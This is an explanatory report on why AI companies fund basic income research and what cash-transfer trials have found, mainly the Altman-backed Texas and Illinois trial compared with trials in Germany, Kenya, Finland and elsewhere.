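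Funding research could be a cheap way for AI companies to protect themselves from new taxes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-off 50 percent tax on the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. With Anthropic valued at $965 billion, the tax would cost its shareholders $482.5 billion. The company's $200 million research pledge would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a tax by about 0.04 percentage points. Nobody could detect so small a change, and shareholders could approve the pledge without caring what the research found.

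Another explanation is that AI developers need customers. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports the futurist Martin Ford's argument that if jobs stop supplying people with purchasing power, something else must. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary whom Knight quotes, hopes AI's leaders will realise how much they need a public that can afford their products. The argument is sound for an economy as a whole but weak for a single donor. A firm that receives 1% of household spending would get back about a cent of each dollar it gave away, so it should want a tax on all firms instead. The effect on spending may also be limited, since Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that debt and poverty allow many people on low incomes to raise their spending only modestly.

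Knight attributes the concern about demand to AI leaders in general, but it does not appear in his quotations from Altman, Amodei and Musk. The concern also can't explain why anyone would pay for a trial, since giving cash to 1,000 people does nothing for national sales. It fits Musk's proposal for payments to the whole country better than it fits any of the research funding.

The money may also serve a company's reputation with staff, investors and the public. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes Anthropic as known for its emphasis on safety. Employees who joined for that reason could well be unhappy if the company warned of job losses and did nothing about them. Investors might see less risk in a firm with friends in government. Huamani also reports that President Trump said of AI companies "giving back" to the public, "I think it'll make it very popular."

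Finally, the research may work as an advertisement. An AI developer would find it awkward to tell a customer that its product can make a tenth of the customer's staff unnecessary. Paying researchers to study what those workers will live on conveys the same estimate, and the expense makes it more believable. Audacy says that AI's proponents "sell the technology" as a possible replacement for people in many jobs. Anthropic made a similar claim to investors. TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reports that the company's share filing opens with a letter in which the founders call AI one of the "most consequential technologies in human history".

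There is good reason to doubt that Amodei's warnings about job losses are advertising. He writes that many people in the industry blame the public's worry on poor marketing, a view he rejects. If they are right, his warnings are bad advertising. He also says that Anthropic helps customers do more with the staff they have, which is an odd thing to stress if the aim is to sell savings on wages.

These explanations lead to different predictions, though they overlap a good deal.

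| Explanation | When the money comes | Unwelcome findings | Taxes on the funder | After disappointing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere preparation | Early, before any pressure | Publishes them | Supports them at real cost | Funds better trials, or explains a change of remedy |
| Protection | When hostile laws look likely | Cares little either way | Backs mild ones to avoid harsh ones | Moves to whatever calms critics |
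| Consumer demand | When household spending weakens | Cares little either way | Backs them if all firms pay | Still wants payments, because spending is the aim |
| Reputation | Near share sales, or after bad publicity | Plays them down | Backs them in general terms | Lets the subject drop |
| Advertisement | When there is something to sell | Cares little, because the warning is the message | Avoids rates and dates | Keeps warning, with or without new trials |

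### When the money came

Sincere preparation best explains Altman's 2016 offer. OpenAI had no product to advertise, no legislator was threatening to tax it, and household spending had not collapsed. Y Combinator did get attention from the offer, but it could have gotten most of that attention without a three-year trial. Altman also put $14 million of his own money into the payments.

The 2026 pledges are harder to interpret. The OpenAI Foundation announced its pledge on 27 May, the same week Senator Elizabeth Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centres. By 2 June, ABC News' *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026) had reported Anthropic's first step towards selling shares to the public. Anthropic pledged its $200 million on 10 June and promised 5 percent of its shares on 18 October. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had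 filed publicly for a listing on Nasdaq.

Those dates support the reputation explanation less strongly than they appear to. Nearly five months passed between the confidential filing and the public one, so almost anything Anthropic announced that summer would have come close to a share sale. The company also had money to spend, because it had raised $65 billion in May, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026). Anthropic describes the research fund as an evolution of a programme it had set up a year before.

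Even a completely sincere company would have scheduled the gift of shares before the listing, because Anthropic's stockholders have to approve it and a private company has fewer of them to persuade. The cash pledge needed no stockholder vote, so the listing may explain more about the pledge's timing, although the political pressure and the new investment came in the same weeks.

OpenAI offers a better test because it has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Wiredesk. If the share sale were the main reason for giving, the OpenAI Foundation would have little reason to hurry. Large, prompt grants would therefore count against the idea that it gives to impress investors, though it might still be giving to calm politicians.

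The idea of a government stake also predates the July headlines. Altman first raised it early in 2025, Gooya News reports, and had advocated shared ownership since 2021. The Financial Times presented the offer as an attempt to reduce political pressure in Washington. That pressure may explain why he pursued the idea in 2026, but not where it came from.

### What happened after unwelcome findings

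In 2024, the researchers on the Texas and Illinois trial reported that recipients worked modestly less, a result that a supporter of basic income would not have wanted. Its publication counts only slightly in the donors' favour, because university economists ran the analysis and public agencies paid for part of it, which left the donors little power to bury the result. The earlier decision by Altman and the other donors to fund a trial on those terms is better evidence of their motives.

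Altman has announced no second cash trial, while Anthropic, which had no part in the first one, has invited proposals for more. Disappointment with the first trial's results may explain Altman's decision, but he was already moving towards ownership before they came out. A sincere donor could also reasonably decide that he had learned enough about cash from one large trial.

Favoring ownership is also convenient for a company's chief executive. Altman argued in 2021 that a tax payable in shares would align the interests of companies, investors and citizens, since people who own shares want the price to rise. A citizen whose income came from a tax on profits would have less reason to care about OpenAI's share price. A tax payable in shares would therefore give millions of people both part of AI's gains and a reason to support AI companies. Altman has openly presented this alignment as an advantage,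 so it is hard to treat it as a hidden motive.

### Whether they back taxes on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have addressed the question of who pays, which one might not expect if they were interested only in appearances. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposes a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to start, according to Fortune (2026), and Axios reports that the paper also calls for taxes on returns from AI and on automated labour. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have applied to the largest companies, and Amodei names taxes on "relevant companies". Musk proposed federal payments without naming a tax. Marinescu told Fortune that the ultrawealthy may support a universal income but be unwilling to pay taxes on their wealth for it.

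Support of this kind costs nothing until a legislature passes a law that sets a tax rate. The headline "Anthropic just proposed taxing itself" goes further than Amodei did. He offered two options, company taxes or a capital gains tax that would fall on all investors, and only if demand for labour fell permanently. He gave no rate for either. Altman gave a rate in 2021, but he also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit it, so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. The limit would protect economic growth, as he said, but it would also protect companies from tax increases by a later Congress.

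Protection explains this pattern best. A 5 percent stake is a large gift by ordinary standards, but it is a tenth of what Sanders wants, and he told Altman that it falls far short. According to a Fortune headline, critics of OpenAI's April paper made a related charge, that its ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Yet a sincere reformer might also open with 5 percent, because companies and the government would be more likely to agree to it. If the funders lobbied for or against a particular bill that would cost them a great deal, their position would distinguish the two explanations.

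### Motive and effect

In some proposals, the public and private reasons cannot be separated. Anthropic wants the government to allow shares in AI companies in tax-favoured investment accounts, which can now hold only index funds. Families would gain a share of the growth the company expects, and AI companies would gain new buyers for their shares. Anthropic published the proposal about a week after news of its confidential filing. Its executives may have had both results in mind, or only the benefit to families.

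Knowing a donor's motives for certain would not show whether the research was good. Jack Dorsey made the largest gift to the Texas and Illinois trial. In the remarks Rajan quotes from his announcement of money for city programmes, he spoke of the wealth gap and inequalities of race and gender, and did not mention AI. Altman had given AI and job loss as a reason. Both men's money went to the same people, chosen by the same lottery, so the measured difference between recipients and the control group would be the same even if one of the men had given out of vanity.

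Motive could matter more in the choice of questions. For example, Altman decided to leave out the cost of living, although rising prices are one of the main objections to a national basic income. A donor who wanted good news would have made that choice, but so would a careful researcher with his budget, because a trial of that size cannot measure how a national basic income would affect prices.

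## What did the trial backed by Sam Altman find?

People who received $1,000 a month in the Texas and Illinois trial worked a little less and spent more than the control group, who received $50 a month. By the end of the three years, they had about as much wealth as the control group and were no healthier or more satisfied with their lives. The researchers have revised several estimates since first publishing results in July 2024, and now put the drop in employment at about twice the original figure.

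### Who took part

The trial accepted people aged 21 to 40 whose household income in 2019 was at most three times the federal poverty line. They lived in ten counties in north central Texas, including the Dallas area, or in nine counties in northern Illinois, including the Chicago area. About half lived in a big-city county and 13 percent in a rural one. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900, so an extra $1,000 a month raised it by around 40 percent. When they joined, 58 percent had a job, 57 percent had children at home and 20 percent had a bachelor's degree.

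These rules suit a study of poverty better than a study of people who lose good jobs to AI. Elizabeth Rhodes, who leads the project, explained the mismatch in *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*, an interview with Onello for Ms. magazine. Altman originally wanted ways to soften job losses from AI, while Rhodes studied how to support low-income families and had written a paper on the negative income tax.

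Most participants (87 percent) joined after getting a letter about a cash programme that would pay "$50 or more" a month. Another 12 percent answered an advertisement in an app for checking food aid balances, and the rest came through Facebook and Instagram. Vivalt and colleagues received replies from 14,573 eligible people and chose whom to enrol by lottery, weighted so that at least a fifth of participants would be white, a fifth Black and a fifth Hispanic, and at least 30 percent would be below the poverty line. The 3,000 people who enrolled resembled the eligible population in those counties on most measures, but more of them rented their homes (79 percent against 67 percent) and more were women.

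Everyone began on $50 a month. Enrolment ran from October 2019 to October 2020, and then a second lottery raised the payment to $1,000 for one person in three. Anyone likely to drop out early had already done so, which made it easier to keep the two groups alike. The delay also gave the researchers months of surveys from before the larger payments began.

### How the researchers measured the results

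Interviewers from the University of Michigan surveyed participants roughly 18 and 30 months after the payments began. Of the 3,000 participants, 97 percent responded the first time and 96 percent the second, which is very high for a study of this length. The two groups' response rates differed by 1.7 percentage points in the first round and 3.2 in the second. The interviews ended in August 2023, two months before the payments did, so that the answers would not reflect people preparing to lose the money.

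Participants also filled in short online surveys every month, for $10 each, and kept 24-hour diaries in a phone app on randomly chosen days. About 87.5 percent of participants let the researchers use their credit reports, college enrolment records and the wage reports that employers must file for unemployment insurance. The researchers could find wage records for only 71 percent of those people in Illinois and 73 percent in Texas. Wage reports also leave out most freelance and gig work.

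The researchers decided in advance to give the later interviews 70 percent of the weight and the earlier ones 30 percent, because they expected some effects to build up over time and wanted the results to depend less on the pandemic. They also adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, since a few will look significant by chance. Several of the more striking findings below are not statistically significant after that adjustment.

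### The drop in employment

In the January 2026 version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group, 63 percent of whom had one. The 95 percent confidence interval for this reduction is 0.8 to 7.4 points.

The estimate changed a good deal across the original paper by Vivalt and colleagues and its revisions of September 2025 and January 2026, as the table shows.

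| Effect of the payments | July 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 95 percent range, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, percentage points | −2.0 | −3.9 | −4.1 | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Hours worked per week | −1.3 to −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Recipient's own yearly income, without the payments | −$1,500 | −$1,800 | −$1,800 | None published |
| Household income lost per extra dollar | At least 21 cents | 29 cents | 28 cents | None published |

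Another version of the abstract by Vivalt and colleagues puts the loss of individual income at about $2,000 a year.

The employment estimate probably changed because the data behind it changed. In the surveys alone, recipients were 2.3 points less likely to have a job, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, so the true effect could be zero. The July 2024 figure is close to this result. In employers' wage reports alone, the gap was 6.6 points, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. The researchers now prefer to combine the two, using wage reports where they have them and survey answers for people who refused access to their reports.

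Neither source is clearly better. The combined measure covers 2,275 participants and the survey measure 2,962. Wage reports could exaggerate the drop if recipients moved into gig work, but recipients did not report doing more gig work. The surveys could understate the drop if recipients were reluctant to admit they had stopped working. Vivalt and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2025 revision because recipients came to value work more and to think worse of people who do not work. A true drop of between about two and seven points would fit the evidence.

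The control group worked 30.3 hours a week on average, counting people without a job as zero, and recipients worked 1.3 hours less. That is about 4 percent, or 67 hours a year. Most of the drop came from people who left their main job or did not take one, and few people made small cuts to their hours. If 4.1 in every 100 people gave up a 40-hour week, average hours would fall by 1.6, which is more than the whole drop. Many low-paid jobs may give workers little choice over their hours. Among participants who had a job at the start, 44 percent said they would rather work more hours or fewer.

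The gap between the groups widened over the first two and a half years, then began to close as recipients looked harder for work before the payments stopped. After the payments ended, wage reports still showed recipients somewhat behind, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers don't know whether the lost work experience will hold recipients back for longer. They may eventually find out, because participants agreed to let them follow their records for 30 years.

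The drop in work varied between groups. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients under 30 were about 4 points less likely to work than similar people in the control group, while those over 30 were just as likely to work. Single parents were 3.9 points less likely to work and worked 2.8 fewer hours a week. The effects were larger in Texas than in Illinois. Vivalt and colleagues suggest this is because $1,000 goes further in Texas, the state's public benefits are less generous, and jobs there were growing faster, so leaving one was less risky. These differences are leads for other studies to test, because those by age and family type are no longer statistically significant after the adjustment for multiple tests, and the researchers had not planned the comparison between states.

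### Earnings rose in both groups

Recipients earned much more at the end of the trial than at the start. Participants enrolled around the time of the pandemic, when many people were out of work. In the following years, jobs came back and low-paid workers' wages rose quickly. The OpenResearch figures below are averages for individual participants.

| Individual yearly income | Recipients | Control group |
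|---|---|---|
| At enrolment | $21,355 | $21,217 |
| Third year, without the payments | $36,278 | $38,167 |
| Increase | $14,923 | $16,950 |
| Third year, with the payments | $48,278 | $38,767 |

Recipients' own income rose by 70 percent and the control group's by 80 percent, so the payments slowed the growth of recipients' earnings. With the payments included, recipients were still about $9,500 a year better off than the control group.

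Lower earnings cancelled out part of the extra money. Recipients got $1,000 a month and the control group $50, a difference of $11,400 a year. The payments reduced recipients' own income from other sources by about $1,800 a year, or 16 cents per extra dollar. They reduced household income from other sources by about $3,200 a year, or 28 cents per extra dollar, so a household that received an extra $100 ended up with about $72 more.

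The 16-cent estimate is uncertain. Most of it comes from wages, which fell by an estimated $1,600 a year, with a 95 percent range from a fall of about $3,400 to a rise of about $200. The household figure depends on an adjustment. When participants were asked for a single household total, their answers implied a fall of $4,300, or 38 cents per dollar. The researchers scaled this down because asking for a single total of individual income had produced a larger estimated fall than adding up the separate sources.

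Later work supports the lower number. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the income of other household members fell by about $1,700 a year. With the $1,800 drop in the recipient's own income, the total is $3,500, or 31 cents per dollar paid out. A government that budgeted only for the recipient's response would miss nearly half of the lost income. But Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the government would lose only about 4 cents in tax revenue per dollar paid out, since people on low incomes pay mainly payroll taxes.

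### What recipients did with the time

In phone diaries, recipients recorded about 12 minutes less paid work a day than the control group, or 1.4 hours a week. Leisure took up the largest part of that time, and they also spent more time driving. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement. On average, recipients did not spend more time caring for relatives or training, which supporters of cash payments often hope they will.

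Another hope is that cash lets people hold out for a better job. Recipients were more likely than the control group to be looking for work, but they applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs over three months, against an average of 5.5. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. OpenResearch interprets this as recipients being more selective.

If so, being selective did not lead to better jobs within three years. The researchers found no improvement across 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, stability and treatment by managers. Recipients' hourly wages were 13 cents lower, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. For a full-time worker, 58 cents an hour is about $1,200 a year, which some people would not call small. The comparison also covers only people who had a job, and the payments affected who had one.

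Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to have an idea for a business. They were not detectably more likely to start one, though an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points remains possible. The businesses participants mentioned were modest, such as printing T-shirts and buying a vending machine for an apartment block. Recipients in their twenties may have studied more, but this result was not statistically significant. Older recipients studied slightly less, if anything.

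OpenResearch published interviews with some of the people behind these averages. Lisa took a lower-paid job in a new field, used the payments to cover the difference, and was earning close to six figures two years later. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, stopped and mostly played games, which he said was good for him. Tessa, who had a brain injury and had been denied disability benefits, left a warehouse job that was damaging her health and did not work again during the trial.

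Stories like these show what an extra $1,000 a month makes possible, but not how often it happens, since people in the control group also change careers and get promoted. The job quality results suggest that successes like Lisa's were either rare or about as common among people who got $50 a month.

### Where the money went

In the January 2026 paper, recipients reported spending $284 a month more than the control group, whose spending averaged $4,169. The margin of error is about plus or minus $96. The largest part of the increase, $133, went to everyday goods and services such as food, transport and clothing. Another $44 went to education, health care and children, $41 to durable goods and car payments, $34 to other things such as gifts to relatives, and $32 to housing. The September 2025 version of the paper had put the total increase at $306.

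Recipients' savings barely changed, although each got $34,200 more over three years than a person in the control group. Sarah Miller, one of the study's economists, summarises its other papers on her page *New Research*. She describes a modest rise in assets that higher debt cancelled out. Recipients rated their finances more highly and had better credit scores than the control group, but they missed debt payments and went bankrupt about as often.

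Of each extra dollar, households reported spending 30 cents and lost 28 cents of earnings, while their net worth fell by 2 cents, which leaves 44 cents unexplained. Vivalt and colleagues think most of this gap was spending that people forgot to report. The federal government's consumer survey captures only about 73 percent of comparable spending in the national accounts. Even after the researchers scaled up each spending category to correct for such underreporting, 25 cents remained unexplained.

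Some of the missing money could be savings. Under the researchers' most optimistic assumption, recipients ended up $5,000 wealthier than the control group, which would account for 15 cents of each dollar. Even then, recipients would have used up most of the money during the trial. This also matters for the work results, because someone who spends a three-year payment as it arrives is likely to cut back on work more during those years than someone who spreads the money over a lifetime.

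Recipients were also more likely to move house. According to the 2025 paper, about 43 percent of the control group moved during the trial, and the share among recipients was 4.1 percentage points higher. Twelve percent of the control group moved to a different labour market, and the share among recipients was 1.8 points higher. The new places did not have measurably better job prospects. The researchers point out that people may have had other good reasons to move, and that the moves were probably worthwhile to them.

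### Health, wellbeing and politics

The payments helped people most in the first year. Miller reports large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security, meaning reliable access to enough food. Mental health also improved but returned to the control group's level by the second year. Recipients used hospitals and emergency departments more and spent about $20 more a month on medical care. Surveys and blood tests showed no improvement in physical health, and the researchers could rule out even very small gains.

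Recipients were also more likely to say they had a disability, at a rate 4.2 percentage points above the control group's 31 percent. More visits to doctors may have led to more diagnoses. Vivalt and colleagues also consider the possibility that people who were not working were more inclined to describe themselves as disabled to avoid the stigma of not having a job. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the last interviews.

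Life satisfaction followed the same pattern as stress. Every measure of wellbeing was higher among recipients in the first year, so a one-year trial would have reached a much more positive conclusion. By the second year the difference was smaller and no longer significant, and by the end it was slightly negative. The 2025 paper found that, over the whole trial, recipients rated their lives 0.04 points lower than the control group did on a scale from 0 to 10, with a margin of about 0.1 points.

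The explanation the researchers favour for the fading is that people get used to a higher income and stop noticing it. Another possible explanation is the pandemic. Payments began in November 2020, before vaccines were widely available, and an extra $1,000 may have relieved more stress then than in 2023. Everyone's payments started in the same month, so the trial can't separate the two explanations.

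The extra money did not change how people took part in politics. Richer Americans vote more often and lean further towards free markets, and one theory is that income itself is the cause. But recipients voted no more than the control group, their views on policy hardly changed, and their trust in government and support for democracy stayed the same. They felt slightly warmer towards some politicians and towards people of their own and other races, probably because they were in a better mood. There was also some evidence that they came to see work as more important, including as a condition for government help, although they worked less.

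### Children and partners

More than 4,000 children lived in participants' households. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found that parents who got the larger payments spent 12.6 percent more on things for their children and supervised them more closely. The overall improvement in parenting was small, about 0.05 standard deviations, which would move an average parent from the 50th percentile to the 52nd if parenting scores follow a bell curve. Parents who started below the poverty line had larger gains and also reported using less physical punishment.

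The recipients' children did not do measurably better. School records showed no consistent effect on attendance, discipline or repeating a grade. In Illinois the recipients' children got somewhat worse grades, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. Parents who received the money also reported more stress and behavioural problems in their children, especially those aged 5 to 17. The researchers think that parents who watch their children more closely may notice more problems. That is plausible, but the children might also have been doing worse, and the parents' reports alone are not enough to tell.

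Three years is a short time to see how the payments affected children. Only about 600 of the children were old enough for college by the end, so the trial could detect only a large change in enrolment. The payments did not lead people to have more children, and the researchers could rule out a rise in births of more than about 15 percent.

Partners also worked less, accounting for about half of the couple's combined cut of 2.5 hours a week. Rhodes and colleagues found that partners were less likely to be promoted or to move to a better job, which suggests a lasting setback for some of them. Other members of the household were significantly more likely to study or train. Some signs of violence between partners became less common, particularly among women, but few people reported any violence and most of these estimates were not significant after adjustment.

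### How the results were received

The researchers published their results in two very different tones, and Rhodes worked on both versions. The abstract by Vivalt and colleagues, written for economists, ends with a "moderate labor supply effect that does not appear offset by other productive activities". OpenResearch's study page, written for the general public, is headed "Cash increases possibility", and its summary of the job results explains the fall in work as a gain in people's agency, or freedom to choose.

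These accounts report the same facts but differ on how to value time off. An economist who counts output sees people who produced less and did not use the time to train or find better jobs, while someone who cares about choice sees people who could finally turn down work they disliked. In their conclusion, the economists give some weight to the second view, writing that recipients have shown "by their own choices" that they prize time away from work.

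The choice of comparison makes an even bigger difference. Supporters can truthfully report that employment among recipients rose from 58 percent to 72 percent, according to OpenResearch, and that their income including the payments more than doubled. But compared with the control group, recipients were less likely to work, earned less, and were no healthier, as opponents can also truthfully report. The opponents' method is better because employment rose in the control group too, but their list leaves out recipients' extra spending, the most direct benefit of giving people money.

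Journalists made similar choices. The Decoder's headline was about recipients spending more on food. Futurism called the results "mixed" and quoted OpenResearch's admission that the early gains had faded and that cash cannot solve problems such as chronic illness or expensive housing. Texas Standard's *$1,000-a-month pilot in Texas and Illinois shows mixed results for low-income families* used the same word. Its interviewer cited a New York Times report on separate research that found monthly payments did little for disadvantaged children, and asked whether the whole idea was "just not going to bear fruit". The guest accepted that large average effects on children had not appeared but said people disagreed about what that meant.

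The public summary still gives the original estimates, so readers who rely on it may think the effect on employment was half as large as the economists now believe.

Before publishing, the researchers asked specialists at the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict the results. As a group, the 43 who answered the employment questions came close, expecting slightly smaller reductions in work than the trial found, though individual guesses varied widely. Vivalt and colleagues found that the specialists were too optimistic about wages and college enrolment. They expected hourly wages to rise and enrolment to increase by 2.5 to 4.4 points, but the estimated increase in enrolment in the last year of the trial was 0.2 points.

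## Do other trials agree, and do they apply to job loss from AI?

Most trials in other places found, like the one in Texas and Illinois, that regular cash reduces work a little at most. Their results differ on whether it makes people happier. None of the trials took place in an economy where AI had caused a shortage of jobs, which is the situation that leads AI developers to talk about cash payments.

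### Seven other trials

| Trial | Who paid | Payment | Length | People paid | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton, California (SEED) | Private donors | $500 a month | 2 years, from 2019 | 125 | More full-time work after a year, but too few people to be sure |
| Baby's First Years, four US metropolitan areas | Federal agencies and about 30 private donors | $333 a month | 6 years 4 months, from 2018 | 400 mothers | No detectable effect on children's development at age four |
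| Kenya, long-term | GiveDirectly's donors | About $23 a month | 12 years, or 2 in some villages | Every adult in 124 villages | No fall in total work after two years |
| Kenya, spillovers | GiveDirectly's donors | About $1,000 | One payment | Over 10,500 households | Recipients and their neighbours both spent more, and prices barely rose |
| Finland | Finnish government | €560 a month | 2 years, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | No detectable effect on employment, better reported wellbeing |
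| Germany | About 140,000 private donors | €1,200 a month | 3 years, from 2021 | 107 | Employment about the same, large and lasting gains in wellbeing |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Google and others | About $1,300 a month | 1 year | Not stated | Interviews only |

Google is the only AI developer that paid directly for one of these programmes, and it has also supported GiveDirectly. Baby's First Years has a looser connection to an AI developer. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) lists the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative among the study's donors. The initiative is the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, which also builds AI models.

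The Bay Area entry is the weakest evidence in the table because it has no control group. A New York Times reporter told Marketplace what the money did for a few families. San José Spotlight's *New income program gives checks to Silicon Valley families* describes another programme that received Google money, which offered 150 families $1,000 a month for two years and planned to study their housing.

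### How much less people worked

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) tracked the German recipients through the records that employers file with the social security system. It estimates that the payments lowered employment by 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of 5.2 points to a rise of 4.6, a range that includes the 4.1-point drop estimated in Texas and Illinois.

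Recipients in both trials worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. The American researchers, with 1,000 recipients, could distinguish that drop from chance, but the Germans, with 107, could not. DIW Berlin, the institute that ran the German trial with a charity, lists a summary on its *Basic Income Pilot Project* web page under a title that translates as "no withdrawal from the labour market". A reader who saw only that title and the American abstract would think the two trials had found opposite results.

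The two groups cut their hours differently. In the United States, most of the drop came from people who had no job at all. In Germany, the share working full time fell by about 5 points and the share working part time rose by about 3, though either change could be due to chance. German law gives many employees a right to ask for shorter hours, which may explain why fewer of them had to choose between a full-time job and none. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that a government would lose about 8 cents in taxes and insurance contributions for each euro paid out, roughly twice the American figure.

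The Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED) became famous for the opposite result. In the first year, full-time employment rose from 28 to 40 percent among recipients and from 32 to 37 percent in the control group, leaving a gap of three points. With 125 recipients and about 200 controls, the margin of error on that gap is about 11 points, so the trial could not show whether the cash raised or lowered employment. Press coverage was also weak evidence because, according to KQED's *Stockton Experiments With Universal Basic Income*, city officials arranged interviews only with recipients who volunteered to talk.

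Finland's government picked 2,000 unemployed people by lottery and replaced their basic unemployment benefit with a payment of about the same size, which they kept if they found a job. Taking a job therefore paid better than under the ordinary rules. Bernhard and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which Verho and colleagues found no effect on employment.

GiveDirectly's long-term trial in Kenya is the only one that pays whole communities for more than a decade. Every adult in 44 villages is to receive about $23 a month for 12 years, and every adult in another 80 villages received the same monthly amount for two years. After two years, both groups had received the same sum, and neither worked less in total than people in villages without payments. But people who expected ten more years of payments had invested more in small businesses than people whose payments were about to stop, so expected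 payments can matter as much as past ones.

### Why wellbeing improved in Germany and not in the United States

*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) combines the German recipients' answers about stress, mood, purpose and life satisfaction into one index. Recipients scored 0.38 standard deviations above the control group during the payments, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. The gap was still 0.36 a year and a half after the payments stopped. In the Texas and Illinois trial, the economists could rule out a mental health gain of more than 0.028 standard deviations, which would move an average person only to the 51st percentile.

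The way the German trial recruited people may have biased its results. More than two million people registered after a public campaign that advertised €1,200 a month, so members of the control group knew what they had missed. The American invitation promised only "$50 or more". About half of the German participants supported universal basic income before the trial began, and some recipients may have wanted the policy to look good. Bohmann and colleagues checked for both problems and judged that neither was likely to explain the results. They had planned to test hair samples for a stress hormone, which would have settled some of the doubt, but too few participants provided usable ones. The gains were still present 18 months after the charity's last payment, when recipients had less reason to please it, which supports the researchers' judgment.

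Bohmann and colleagues think the main difference is how many people shared the money. Their German trial enrolled only people who lived alone, so each person had €1,200. The American payments went to households with three members on average, which works out to $333 a person. The mothers in Baby's First Years usually had one or two older children as well as the new baby, so their $333 payment came to about $100 a person. Marketplace reports that a Bay Area recipient named Weeks was supporting her toddler, mother and sister within three months, so her $1,300 came to $325 for each of the four.

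The German recipients used the money much as the sharing explanation would suggest. They saved more than a third of it, travelled more, and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. But these comparisons are between whole countries, and Germany differs from the United States in many other ways. For instance, almost all Germans have health insurance, so they had to spend less of the cash on medical bills. A more direct test would compare American recipients who lived alone with those who did not.

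Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that the American recipients lost some of the benefit by working less, since a job provides company and structure. This explanation is weaker because it relies on a difference in employment between the two trials that the German sample is too small to establish.

Poverty doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. If money helped the poorest people most, the Americans should have gained more than the Germans, 94 percent of whom had a job at the start. Payments in rural Kenya do bring large gains in spending and assets, but $1,000 there can buy livestock or a metal roof, while an American family can spend the same sum on one month's rent.

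The length of the payments also explains little. The German and American trials both lasted three years, and Baby's First Years has run longer. The pandemic is also a poor explanation for why the American gains faded, because payments in Germany began during it, in 2021, and the gains there held up long after it.

The pandemic may still have hidden some of the benefits in Baby's First Years. Noble and colleagues estimate that mothers in the trial qualified for about $15,000 in tax credits and relief payments in 2021, almost four times the $4,000 a year that the trial paid. Inflation also cut the value of the trial's payments by about 18 percent over the study period. But they had found no effect on mothers' reports of their children's health before, during or after the pandemic.

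When the children turned four, the researchers tested their vocabulary and self-control, measured their brain activity, and asked mothers about the children's behaviour. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups on these main outcomes or on three others. The trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a child from the 50th percentile to the 58th, but it would probably have missed an effect half that size. However, only two of the six measures on which the researchers had predicted a benefit showed a difference in that direction, so there is little sign of a gain that a larger trial would have found.

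The mothers did spend more on their children and read to them more. According to *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing*, they also had higher incomes and less poverty, but they did not report less hardship. If anything, they were slightly more distressed than the control group.

### The 2025 dispute over the American results

In August 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed several of these findings in The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would*. She wrote that the effects of thousands of dollars were "practically invisible in the data". Besides Baby's First Years and the Texas and Illinois trial, she described one in Compton, California, which paid $500 a month for two years. The Compton researchers found no significant effect on psychological wellbeing, financial security or work, but the recipients' other income fell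 by an average of $333 a month. That is about 67 cents per dollar paid, compared with 28 cents in Texas and Illinois.

Piper also accused researchers and journalists of playing down disappointing results. Her main example was a programme for homeless people in Denver whose website described a "remarkable increase in home rent and ownership". By the end, 44 percent of people who got $1,000 a month had found housing, compared with 48 percent of those who got a large lump sum followed by $500 a month and 43 percent of the control group, who got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, who led the analysis of work in the Texas and Illinois trial, told Piper that larger and more credible studies tend to find worse effects, while the press prefers to cover small pilots with good news.

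Piper overstated her case when she wrote that the studies were large enough to rule out even small benefits. The Texas and Illinois trial was large enough to do this for health, but Baby's First Years was not large enough to do it for children's development. She also left out the German results, which DIW Berlin had published that April. Her warning about publicity is better supported, and Stockton's employment figures are a good example of the problem.

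Matt Bruenig, a columnist at the same magazine, continued the argument with Piper in *Mad Libs* later that week. He objected that she was judging cash by the wrong standard. Old-age pensions and disability benefits exist to give an income to people who are not working, and nobody calls a pension a failure because the retiree still has no job. He pointed out that a larger child tax credit halved American child poverty in 2021 and that the rate doubled when the credit expired. A similar reply in Basic Income Today noted that Social Security keeps more than 20 million Americans above the poverty line each year.

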